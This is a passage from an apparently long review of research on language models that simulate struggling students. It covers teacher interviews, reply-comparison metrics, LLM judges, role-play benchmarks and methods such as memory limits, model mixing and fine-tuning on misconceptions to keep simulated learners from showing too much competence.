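The teachers also found the simulated students emotionally flat. Eight of the 12 had noticed no particularly emotional responses, and half described the messages as positive overall, with occasional gratitude or relief. Their real pupils mostly react to confusion with frustration, fear or embarrassment. Eight teachers said that some of their pupils give up or go quiet, but the simulated students kept trying. All but one thought the flatness might partly come from communicating only in text, where they couldn't see a pupil's face or posture.

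The MathDial records support the teachers' impression. After each conversation, the teacher marked whether it felt typical of a sixth-grader. The simulated students overcame their confusion in 83% of the typical conversations but only 43% of the others. Yet they sounded about as cheerful in the group where they failed more often. On an automatic measure of positive and negative language, their messages averaged 0.18 in the typical conversations and 0.17 in the others.

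The simulated students also talked too much, writing 68% of the words in their conversations, compared with 12% to 34% for real students in other collections. The comparison is imperfect because those collections include whole-class mathematics lessons, where one teacher does most of the talking, and one-to-one language lessons. Still, the teachers had marked 79% of the MathDial conversations as typical, so asking a general question about realism evidently doesn't reveal that the simulated students talk too much.

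GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and Martynova and colleagues interviewed only a few teachers, most of them British. But the complaint persists in more recent work. *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (Cao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated students produced by simple prompts are often inauthentic in their knowledge as well as their language.

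### Comparing each reply with a real student's

A teacher's impression doesn't establish what a real student would have said at the same point. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) used online chats between British pupils and human mathematics tutors on the Eedi platform. They gave a model the conversation up to one of the tutor's messages, had it write the student's next reply, and compared this with what the student had actually written. They repeated this for the student's turns in 382 conversations.

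They used seven measures, each from 0 to 1:

- Kind of move. Both replies should do the same thing: answer a question, ask for information, express confusion, acknowledge the tutor or go off topic.
- Right or wrong. If the tutor asked a question, both replies should be correct or both incorrect.
- Specific error. If the real student made a mistake, the simulated student should make the same one.
- Change in knowledge. Both replies should change a separate model's estimate of the student's skills by similar amounts.
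- Similar meaning. Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of the two texts.
- Shared words. ROUGE-L measures how many words the replies have in common in the same order.
- Tutor's response. A model trained on tutors' messages should find the tutor's real next message probable after the simulated reply.

In one example of the knowledge measure, a tutor asked what 3/5 becomes when its denominator is 10. The real student typed "c", the letter of the correct option, and the simulated student typed "6/10". Both were right, but "c" could have been a lucky guess. For each of six skills, the researchers sorted the change in estimated knowledge after each reply into one of five bins. The real and simulated replies were one bin apart on four skills and two bins apart on the other two, a total of 8 out of a possible 24, so the similarity was 1 − 8/24, or 0.67. However, the model that estimates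 knowledge is weak. Given a correct and an incorrect future answer, it ranks the correct one higher only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The table compares three prompts with two stages of training. The basic prompt and the prompt with a summary used GPT-4.1, and the reasoning prompt used GPT-5 mini. The summary described the student's behavior in the whole conversation, including later turns, so it revealed some of the answers. The trained model was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. It was first trained to imitate real students' replies, then trained on pairs of its own replies to prefer the one that scored higher on the measures.

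| Measure | Basic prompt | Reasoning prompt | Prompt with summary | Trained to imitate | Trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of move | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Right or wrong | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Specific error | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Change in knowledge | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Similar meaning | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
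| Shared words | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Tutor's response | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Training clearly improved the wording, but it hardly helped the models reproduce students' errors. When a real student made a mistake, the trained model made the same one at most 7% of the time. The rate was 2% with the basic prompt and only 19% with a prompt that described the student's behaviour in advance. The prompted models were slightly better than the trained ones at matching whether a student's reply was right or wrong, but mainly because they nearly always answered correctly, as real students usually do.

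In one of the conversations, a student called Leo needed the number that gives 1/6 when multiplied by 5/8. The correct method is to divide 1/6 by 5/8, but Leo suggested dividing 5/8 by 1/6. When GPT-4.1 played Leo using a description of his personality, it wrote, "Um, so would I divide 1/6 by 5/8?" The reply sounds unsure but has the right method. GPT-5 mini didn't sound unsure, and it worked out the final answer, 4/15. Only the further-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B reproduced Leo's mistake.

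Leo's case also shows a flaw in comparing texts by similarity. With an example conversation in its prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote, "So like, 1/6 divided by 5/8?" The reply scored 0.90 for similar meaning, although it reverses the fractions, which turns Leo's wrong method into the right one. A developer who relied on this measure alone would count the reply as a success.

The real students wrote 4.11 words per message on average, and their tutors wrote 14.84. If both sent the same number of messages, the students wrote about 22% of the words, within the range Martynova and colleagues found for real students. GPT-4.1 with an example conversation averaged 10.89 words. The further-trained model's messages were too short, averaging 2.28 words. It always chose the most probable next word, and because 62% of real replies have three words or fewer, the most probable reply is usually very short. Its replies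 also rarely contained typos and varied too little from one student to another.

The two studies seem to disagree about how often simulated students ask questions. One of the teachers who had worked with GPT-3.5 said the simulated students never asked anything to help them understand, whereas Scarlatos and colleagues found that prompted models asked for information more often than real students. The studies used different models and prompts, but the labels may also explain part of the disagreement. The automatic classifier counted some of the hesitant replies to Leo's problem as requests for information because of their questioning tone, although they were tentative answers rather than questions from a pupil who wants to understand.

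These scores have no known maximum, because a real student could reasonably have replied in several ways. The test also restores the real conversation before every reply, so a mistake in one reply can't affect the next and the scores can't measure drift.

### Judging without a real student's reply

Scarlatos and colleagues checked their automatic measures against three people who had taught or tutored mathematics. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Agreement between the people and the automatic measures was 0.69 on whether replies were right or wrong and 0.61 on whether they contained the same error. The people agreed with one another at 0.72 and 0.62, only slightly more than they agreed with the automatic measures. But the LLM judge behind both measures was given the real student's reply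 for comparison. Most developers of simulated learners have no such reply, so a judge has to decide from the conversation alone whether the simulated reply fits the level.

In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can't judge how well somebody plays a role if it can't recognise the role. They gave models short exchanges from novels, Chinese screenplays and educational videos, with descriptions of four or five possible speakers. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the right speaker 68.8% of the time, while twenty undergraduates and PhD students averaged 90.8%.

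The people and the models answered different sets of questions. The benchmark leaves out exchanges that one model, Qwen-max, found easy, which makes models look worse than they would on ordinary conversations. The people answered only 50 questions, chosen because DeepSeek-R1 had answered them wrongly with high confidence. People still found most of these easy, and the researchers think they would probably have scored even higher on a random sample. At least one published example is confusing, because Tywin Lannister is marked as the correct speaker but the accompanying analysis supports Tyrion.

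The questions closest to judging a learner's level come from a video series in which an expert explains a subject to a child, a teenager, a college student, a graduate student and another expert. Models had to work out which of the five levels a passage belonged to. Gemini 2.5 Pro was again the best, at 62.1%, and GPT-4.1 reached 34.7%, where guessing would give 20%. The correct level was among Gemini's top two choices 84.4% of the time. Only two of the 50 questions given to people were of this kind. Participants gave 35 correct answers out of 40, but two questions are too few to establish how well people recognise a level.

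After looking at individual mistakes, the researchers suspected that models rely too much on style. In an exchange from a Harry Potter novel, Harry wonders why Ron doesn't understand, and the reply addresses Harry by name. Gemini attributed the reply to Hermione because it sounded measured and logical. A judge that relies on style in this way could accept a simulated pupil who borrows correctly in a child's voice. The evidence is only a handful of examples, and the newest models in the study date from mid-2025. Reasoning models generally did better, so current models may have improved.

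Two versions of ByteDance's Doubao model that had been trained to play characters were worse at recognising them than the versions they were built from. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that the model that plays a pupil best is also the best judge of one.

### How model scores compare with experts' scores

*Exploring LLM-based Student Simulation for Metacognitive Cultivation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM judges with specialists in academic advising. Its simulated students had trouble with aspects of studying such as planning, concentrating or coping with pressure. Each had a randomly generated profile of personality traits, study habits and motivation. One LLM judge scored whether the student could explain apparent contradictions in the profile, and another scored whether the student's behaviour in a conversation matched it. Both scored out of 10.

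On average, the judges' scores were 1.01 points away from the experts' on profiles and 1.69 on behaviour. The researchers then adjusted each score towards those of students with similar profiles, which reduced the errors to 0.70 and 0.85.

A smaller average error doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. Suppose experts give three students 6, 7 and 8, and a judge gives them 8, 7 and 6. The average error is 1.33. Changing all the judge's scores to 7 halves the error, but the scores no longer distinguish the students. Adjusting scores towards those of similar students may have had some of this effect. The ranking also improved, though it remained poor. The judges' five best students included none of the experts' choices before the adjustment and two afterwards.

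The judges made mistakes in both directions. One student's profile described low conscientiousness and a tendency to get distracted, but the student talked in conversation about using planners and creating a structured environment. The judge accepted this explanation and gave 7 out of 10, although a model playing a struggling student should have trouble explaining good habits fluently. In a similar case, experts gave a student 4 for calmly describing sensible study strategies that didn't fit the profile.

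In another case, a simulated student often felt anxious about studying but had no trouble with tests. The judge scored this 4 because it saw a contradiction, while the experts gave an average score of 7.3 because many real students are like that. The judge and the experts agreed more closely on a simulated student that dropped its role and began giving study advice.

Selecting students by these scores also made those with strong confidence and self-regulation much more common, although the purpose was to simulate students who lack such strengths. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models, which tend to sound confident and organised whatever profile they are given. Filtering for consistency can therefore favour the roles that are easiest for a model to play.

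Teachers aren't perfect judges either. Two thirds of those interviewed by Martynova and colleagues had noticed simulated students losing track of the conversation, but just as many said that real pupils do the same. One teacher, whose pupils often have dyslexia, thought some of the simulated students' misreadings resembled it. A model's failure can look like a child's difficulty, especially to someone who has met many children who have it.

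Judging is easier when a profile and a codebook define what counts as a failure. Xu and colleagues' study used both, and its LLM judges matched human reviewers 81% of the time. A simple program can check whether Raphael answered 315 or 295, so people and language models only need to assess his explanations and voice.

### What general role-play benchmarks test

Developers can't choose a model for a simulated learner only by its score on a general role-play benchmark, because these benchmarks mostly test other things. *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* (El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues, 2025) presents RPEval, which tests emotional understanding, decision-making, moral alignment and staying in character. A model could do well on the first three and still play a pupil who is far too good at arithmetic.

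PersonaGym (2024) tests whether a model acts and speaks as its persona would, justifies its actions, stays consistent and avoids toxic language. Its personas differ in age and occupation, but it doesn't test one persona at increasing levels of expertise. RoleMRC (2025) comes closer to the problem of withheld knowledge. It combines role-play with questions about a passage, and some characters have to decline questions beyond their abilities. Raphael should usually answer with his wrong rule instead of declining.

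PersonaEval includes the full range from child to expert, but it tests whether a model can recognise those levels in human speech, not whether it can play them. A benchmark for simulated learners could use the same videos by having a model take the place of the child, the college student or the expert, and then comparing both its wording and its ideas with what the real person said.

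## Methods that limit what the model can use

A model prompted to play a less capable persona still has all its knowledge available. Several research groups have instead tried to restrict what the model can use. Their methods act on the text the model reads, the procedure it follows to reach an answer, the probabilities it gives to possible next words, or its weights, which are the numbers that store what it learned in training.

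### Deleting the text

After the near-perfect scores in their pilot study, Balog and Bakken built a simulated reader with a limited memory. The model first reads a text as a Norwegian 5th-grader and writes down a few facts. The program then deletes the text, and the model answers questions from its notes.

In one version, the model writes down four facts before it sees a question. The researchers chose four because adults hold about four items in working memory, and 10- and 11-year-olds hold no more than that. In the other version, which imitates a pupil who scans the text for an answer, the model sees the question first and writes down the two facts that seem most relevant.

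The four-fact version brought the simulated scores much closer to real ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the divergence from real pupils fell from 0.679 to 0.093. To find out why, the researchers compared it with three alternatives on two of their six models:

- Below-average prompt. The prompt says that the pupil answers about two out of three questions correctly and makes realistic mistakes on the harder ones.
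- Random flipping. Enough correct answers become wrong, at random, to match the real pupils' average.
- Random facts. The model writes down 12 facts, and the program keeps four of them at random.

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B: divergence | Llama 3.3 70B: item-difficulty correlation | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: divergence | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: item-difficulty correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical-pupil prompt | 0.679 | 0.241 | 0.713 | 0.290 |
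| Below-average prompt | 0.661 | 0.220 | 0.106 | 0.340 |
| Random flipping | 0.102 | 0.216 | 0.093 | 0.266 |
| Four random facts | 0.084 | 0.304 | 0.100 | 0.316 |
| Four facts chosen by the model | 0.093 | 0.301 | 0.086 | 0.304 |
| Two facts chosen for the question | 0.475 | 0.455 | 0.470 | 0.454 |

The below-average prompt had little effect on Llama, whose average score stayed about 28 percentage points too high. It worked fairly well on Gemini, whose divergence was close to that of the four-fact version and whose item-difficulty correlation was slightly better. For Gemini, a more explicit prompt achieved most of what the memory limit did.

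Random flipping reduced the divergence almost as much as the four facts did, so Llama's improvement doesn't show that it had begun to read like a child. The memory limit had a clearer advantage over flipping in which questions the model missed. It raised Llama's rank correlation with the real difficulties from 0.179 to 0.297, whereas flipping nearly eliminated the correlation.

Four random facts worked about as well as the four the model rated most important. How many facts the model keeps therefore seems to matter more than which ones. But the model had already picked all 12 facts as important, so the comparison doesn't cover a child who remembers a funny detail and misses the main point.

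Even the best of these correlations is only about half as strong as the correlation between the two halves of the real pupils. The four-fact version stayed below random guessing for all six models. The two-fact version beat guessing for four of them, but its scores remained much too high, with Llama about 24 points above the real average. No version closely matched both the pupils' scores and the difficulty of the questions.

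A model can also fill gaps in its notes. If the notes include that Anna left her coat at home and caught a cold, but not that it was snowing, the model could still easily answer a multiple-choice question about the weather. Balog and Bakken acknowledge that their simulator keeps its general knowledge of language and its ability to rule out unlikely options.

The method also works only when the answer depends on text the program can delete. The model playing Raphael learned to borrow in subtraction during training, and no change to its input will remove that skill.

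### Predicting the answer from past work

In *Embracing Imperfection*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a system that imitates individual students who are learning to program in Python. It receives 40 of a student's past exercises, each with the student's program, whether it was correct, and a description of what the student did. It then predicts the program the student would write for a new exercise, including likely mistakes.

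Like the later system of Jiang and colleagues, it predicts the student's performance before writing the answer:

1. The model lists the concepts that each past exercise required and records whether the student handled them well. It then summarises the student's grasp of each concept.
2. For a new exercise, it finds the five most relevant concepts and the past exercise that shares the most of them. From these, it predicts whether the student will succeed and, if not, what will go wrong.
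3. It writes a program and revises it to fit the prediction. In each round it produces two versions, scores them from 0 to 1 and keeps the better one. It stops after three rounds, or earlier if a version scores at least 0.9.

Searching by concept avoids misleading similarities in wording. "Calculate the factorial of a number" is worded much like "calculate the double of a number", but a student who can do the second may not know how to do the first.

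The main test covered 15 students with ten new exercises each. GPT-4o's predictions of whether a student would succeed were correct 94% of the time, compared with at most 47% for five simpler ways of using the student's records. Other models gained much less, so the procedure's benefit depends heavily on the model used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 61% with the best simpler method to 65%, and GPT-3.5 rose from 54% to 56%.

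Most of the improvement came from the prediction. An LLM judge rated how well GPT-4o's programs matched the students' real ones on a scale from 1 to 5. With the prediction but no revision, the programs scored 3.32, and revision raised the score to 3.65. When people rated the programs, the full method scored 3.75, and the next-best version, which reasoned step by step instead of revising, scored 3.70.

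Revision can make a simulation worse, because it moves the program towards the prediction even when the prediction is wrong. With one of the simpler prediction methods, revision lowered GPT-4o's score from 2.27 to 2.11.

The method was least accurate for the weakest students, whom models already simulate worst. Strong students usually write correct programs, which a model can easily do too, but a weak student's program can be wrong in many ways, and the model has to reproduce that student's particular mistakes. The method also needs a lot of information about each student. Accuracy improved as the number of past exercises rose from 10 to 40, and Wu and colleagues hired ten annotators to describe the students' work.

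### Mixing a strong model with a weak one

*PS²* changes the probabilities from which a model chooses its next word. A model gives every possible next word a score, and a standard formula, softmax, converts these scores into probabilities. PS² combines the scores of a strong model and a weak model that has been trained to make mistakes:

combined score = (1 − p) × weak model's score + p × strong model's score

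The ratio p runs from 0 (the weak model alone) to 1 (the strong model alone). Suppose both models are about to answer 325 − 30, and the only candidates are the correct answer, 295, and Raphael's answer, 315. In this invented example, the strong model scores them 4 and 0, and the weak model scores them 0 and 2.

| p | Combined score of 295 | Combined score of 315 | Probability of 295 |
|---|---|---|---|
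| 0 | 0 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 98% |

The strong model was a Llama model with 3 or 8 billion parameters, and the weak one had 1 billion. To train the weak model without data from real students, the researchers had GPT-4o write wrong answers with either conceptual errors, which come from misunderstanding a principle, or procedural errors, which come from carrying out a step incorrectly.

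A developer still has to decide which value of p corresponds to which student. If test scores are available, the researchers try many evenly spaced values, measure the model's accuracy on the test questions at each one, and choose the value that brings it closest to the students' average score. For example, if the model scores 52% with a p of 0.4 and 61% with a p of 0.5, they use 0.5 for a group of students who average 60%. Without test scores, they space the levels evenly.

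The paper also offers a proof that p controls the output smoothly, but the proof wrongly concludes that the divergence from the strong model rises with p. By the paper's own formula, the divergence falls as p rises, reaching zero when p is 1. The corrected result supports the method's basic idea that a higher p brings the output closer to the strong model. It doesn't guarantee that accuracy rises with each increase in p, so this has to be tested.

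The researchers tested PS² on 422 mathematics questions from Eedi, with three, five and seven levels of student. PS² kept the levels in the correct order each time, even with the finer divisions, where prompts reversed some levels. In the most striking reversal, a prompt gave each level a different share of the relevant mathematical knowledge, and the lowest level, which received the least, was the most accurate. The researchers suggest that the long lists of knowledge distracted the model from the question.

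PS² also predicted the difficulty of these questions somewhat better than prompts did. With the 3-billion-parameter model, its predictions correlated with the real difficulties at 0.44, compared with 0.38 for a prompt that stated the student's level. Matching p to test scores contributed little to this improvement, since evenly spaced values reached 0.43. With the larger model, it raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.45.

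The benefit of training on errors is less clear. The researchers compared simulated answers to science questions with real students' answers on three measures of similarity and variety. Training the weak model on errors improved two of the measures, but a weak model without this training did slightly better on the third. Some of the benefit may therefore come just from mixing in a smaller model.

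The ratio p controls how often the simulated student makes mistakes, but not which misconception causes them. The errors are based on what GPT-4o predicts students will get wrong, so PS² can simulate a weaker class but not necessarily a particular student such as Raphael. The program also mixes the two models' scores separately for each word, so an explanation could begin with the weak model's mistake and end with the strong model's correct answer. Developers need both models' scores for every candidate word, which commercial models don't always provide.

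### Training a model to follow an ability value

Training changes the model's weights. In *SMART*, Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models to write answers at a given ability level on the item response scale. They used about 85,000 answers by American sixth-graders to 49 open-ended reading questions, and about 11,000 programs by first-year college students for 50 Java exercises.

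The model first learned to reproduce each student's real answer from the question and the student's ability. This taught it what students' answers look like, but the ability value had too little influence on its answers. The researchers therefore trained it further on pairs of real answers to the same question, one better suited to the student's ability than the other.

Suppose the reading questions are worth up to two marks, and the item response model gives a weak student a 70% chance of scoring 0, a 25% chance of scoring 1 and a 5% chance of scoring 2. If this student's real answer scored 0, the language model learns to prefer it to another student's answer that scored 2, even though it is the worse answer. For a strong student, the language model would usually learn to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

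To test the result, the researchers requested many different ability levels and had another trained model mark the answers. They then calculated the rank correlation between the requested levels and the marks.

| Method | Reading questions | Java exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.02 to 0.04 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| Trained on real answers | 0.45 to 0.52 | 0.17 to 0.22 |
| Trained further on pairs | 0.73 to 0.77 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

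The ranges cover models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. In the prompt-only condition, the models received one of ten verbal descriptions, from "minimal" to "mastery", instead of a number, so an unfamiliar numerical scale can't explain their failure.

Better agreement with the requested ability did not always produce better estimates of difficulty. On the reading questions, the pairs raised the larger model's correlation with the real difficulties from 0.61 to 0.67. On the Java exercises, they lowered it from 0.43 to 0.39, although the ranking improved. With only about 50 questions in each set, differences of this size are uncertain.

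The simulated students with high ability also struggled. When a question asked for the main idea of a passage, even they tended to list facts from it, which earned only partial credit and made such questions look harder than they were. This may be because the models are small. Some answers copied the passage, repeated themselves or had nothing to do with the question.

The choice of pairs probably favours typical performances, although real students are more erratic. If a weak student happens to write an excellent answer, few or no other answers will match that student's ability less closely, so the excellent answer adds little to the further training.

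### Training on one student's records

Yang and colleagues' StudentSim starts from pooled records because most students leave too few of their own. The typical learner in its collection of English learners' essays, for example, wrote three. A model trained on the pooled records of 100 or 200 students in a subject learns common mistakes and how to respond to a tutor. In mathematics, this model learns from 23,400 records, and each student's copy then learns from 153.

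The benchmark covers 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. It measures two abilities on records that the simulators have not seen. Behavioural fidelity is how well a simulator reproduces what the student did alone. In chess, the simulator has to choose the same move as the student, and in mathematics, the same answer from four options. In writing, its essay should contain a similar number and mix of errors to the student's. Guidance responsiveness is how often the simulator reaches the corrected answer after a tutor has commented on the student's mistake.

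| Subject | Measure | Baseline | GPT-5.4 | StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Fidelity | 0.454 | 0.232 | 0.515 |
| Chess | Responsiveness | 0.272 | 0.719 | 0.907 |
| English writing | Fidelity | 0.513 | 0.514 | 0.562 |
| English writing | Responsiveness | 0.020 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| Mathematics | Fidelity | 0.492 | 0.612 | 0.638 |
| Mathematics | Responsiveness | 0.613 | 0.710 | 0.918 |

In chess, the baseline is Maia2, a program that predicts human moves from a player's rating but can't read a tutor's comments. In the other subjects, the baseline is the small Qwen model that StudentSim starts from. GPT-5.4 received a description of each student in its prompt.

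StudentSim's clearest success is in chess. In one position, three players chose three different moves. Maia2 predicted the same move for all of them, and GPT-5.4 got all three wrong. StudentSim got all three right, although it predicts only about half of moves correctly overall. In mathematics, its fidelity is less than three percentage points higher than GPT-5.4's, so prompting seems to capture most of what can be predicted about these students' answers.

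The responsiveness scores are harder to interpret. All the guidance in the benchmark addresses the student's actual mistake, so a simulator that corrected itself after any comment would score full marks, although the test of misconceptions under feedback counts that behaviour as a failure. A higher score also isn't necessarily more realistic. StudentSim's mathematics students corrected 92% of their mistakes, whereas real pupils in the Eedi trial corrected 65% after a written hint. The questions and guidance differed, but the gap suggests the simulated students may be too easy to teach.

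Yang and colleagues also used the simulator to train a chess tutor. The tutor commented on a player's bad move, the simulated student chose again, and the tutor earned a reward if the new move was better. Competitive players judged 90.5% of the trained tutor's comments free of misleading errors, compared with 75.7% for the tutor before this training and 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student.

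The reward for the tutor trained with StudentSim also penalised comments that misdescribed the board and rewarded the intended teaching style. The reward for the tutor trained with GPT-5.4 did neither, so the comparison doesn't show that StudentSim is the better student. The researchers argue that these additions should count in StudentSim's favour because they depend on its internal representations. But the board check alone could account for much of the gain in accuracy. The experiment also used the pooled model, not the simulators of individual students.

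### Rewarding a stable persona

The methods above mainly concern single answers. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* trains a model to stay in role throughout a conversation. The model plays a student, a patient or a chat partner and talks with another model. An LLM judge checks whether each line from the role-playing model fits the persona in the prompt. Lines that fit earn a reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar lines. Because the model sees the whole conversation so far, it can learn to stay in role late in a long exchange as well as at the start.

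The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way and measured how often its lines fitted the prompt. Compared with the untrained model, the score rose by 58.5% for the chat partner, 37.6% for the patient and 20.6% for the student. It stayed high as conversations grew to 60 turns. The student score rose least partly because it had less room to improve. In an earlier test, 82% of the untrained model's lines as a student already fitted the prompt, and a rise of 20.6% from there would reach about 99%.

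This is good evidence that training can reduce persona drift, but it provides little evidence about competence leakage. The student personas were learning styles, and a model can consistently express a preference for lectures without hiding anything it knows. For Raphael, the judge would have to check each line against his wrong rule and recognise that 295 breaks the role even when the rest of the sentence sounds like him.

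The same kind of judgement served as both the reward and the main test, so the model may partly have learned to score well on that judgement. The researchers also had people rate ten of the trained model's conversations, and they report that these ratings support the improvement.

The reward also penalises any departure from the prompt. The researchers acknowledge that real people change their minds, and that their method may penalise justified changes. A simulated pupil trained this way might resist good teaching as firmly as bad, unless the persona specified what should change the pupil's views. The training on selective feedback by Do, Sonkar and Sachan comes closer to making this distinction, because it rewards a change of answer after the right comment.

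### What training on errors can damage

A model trained on learners' mistakes may lose abilities that the learner should have. *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model* (2024) found that models scored lower on several benchmarks of factual knowledge and reasoning after training on dialogues between students and tutors. Adding special markers called "hallucination tokens" recovered some but not all of the loss.

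Sonkar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions*, studied the problem under more controlled conditions. They wrote a program that generates 16 types of linear equation with worked solutions. Each solution is either correct or contains one of 20 misconceptions that earlier studies found in secondary school pupils. For example, a pupil might multiply only the first term in a bracket, turning 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5 instead of 6x + 15.

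The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B until it solved at least 90% of the equations correctly, then trained copies of it on one misconception each. A copy typically needed 400 to 800 examples to learn its misconception, gaining what Yuan and colleagues call fidelity of error. But it also became worse at equations to which the misconception didn't apply, so it lost what they call the boundary of competence.

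Mixing correct solutions into the training data largely solved this. In some cases, one correct example for every four wrong ones was enough. The copies still made the intended mistake and recovered their accuracy on the other equations.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in three small models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. They conclude that a model trained on a single misconception applies it too widely. Accuracy fell on unrelated equations, but their measurements don't show whether the new wrong answers came from the misconception or from more general damage.

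When the researchers trained the models on ten misconceptions at once, the models learned to reproduce the errors, and their accuracy when asked for correct solutions no longer fell but rose, from 93% to 98%. The researchers suggest that seeing many different errors helps a model distinguish wrong reasoning from right. This took a lot of data, since with 80 examples of each misconception, only one of the ten reached 90% accuracy. The trained models simulate a tutor who knows many common mistakes and can still solve the problem, rather than a pupil who believes one of them.

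This success depended on worked solutions. Models trained on final answers alone reproduced the misconceptions less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples, and for several misconceptions the rate was below 1%. A wrong final answer doesn't show which step went wrong, so the models had no rule to learn.

Training on real pupils' work is difficult because most tests record only the final answer. StudentSim's mathematics simulators, for example, learn from the options students chose. The simulators may predict a student's next choice quite well without learning the misconception behind it.

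If the findings from algebra carry over to subtraction, a long list of answers such as 351 and 315 would not be enough to train a model to play Raphael. The developer would also need his column-by-column working and correct solutions to the problems he can do.
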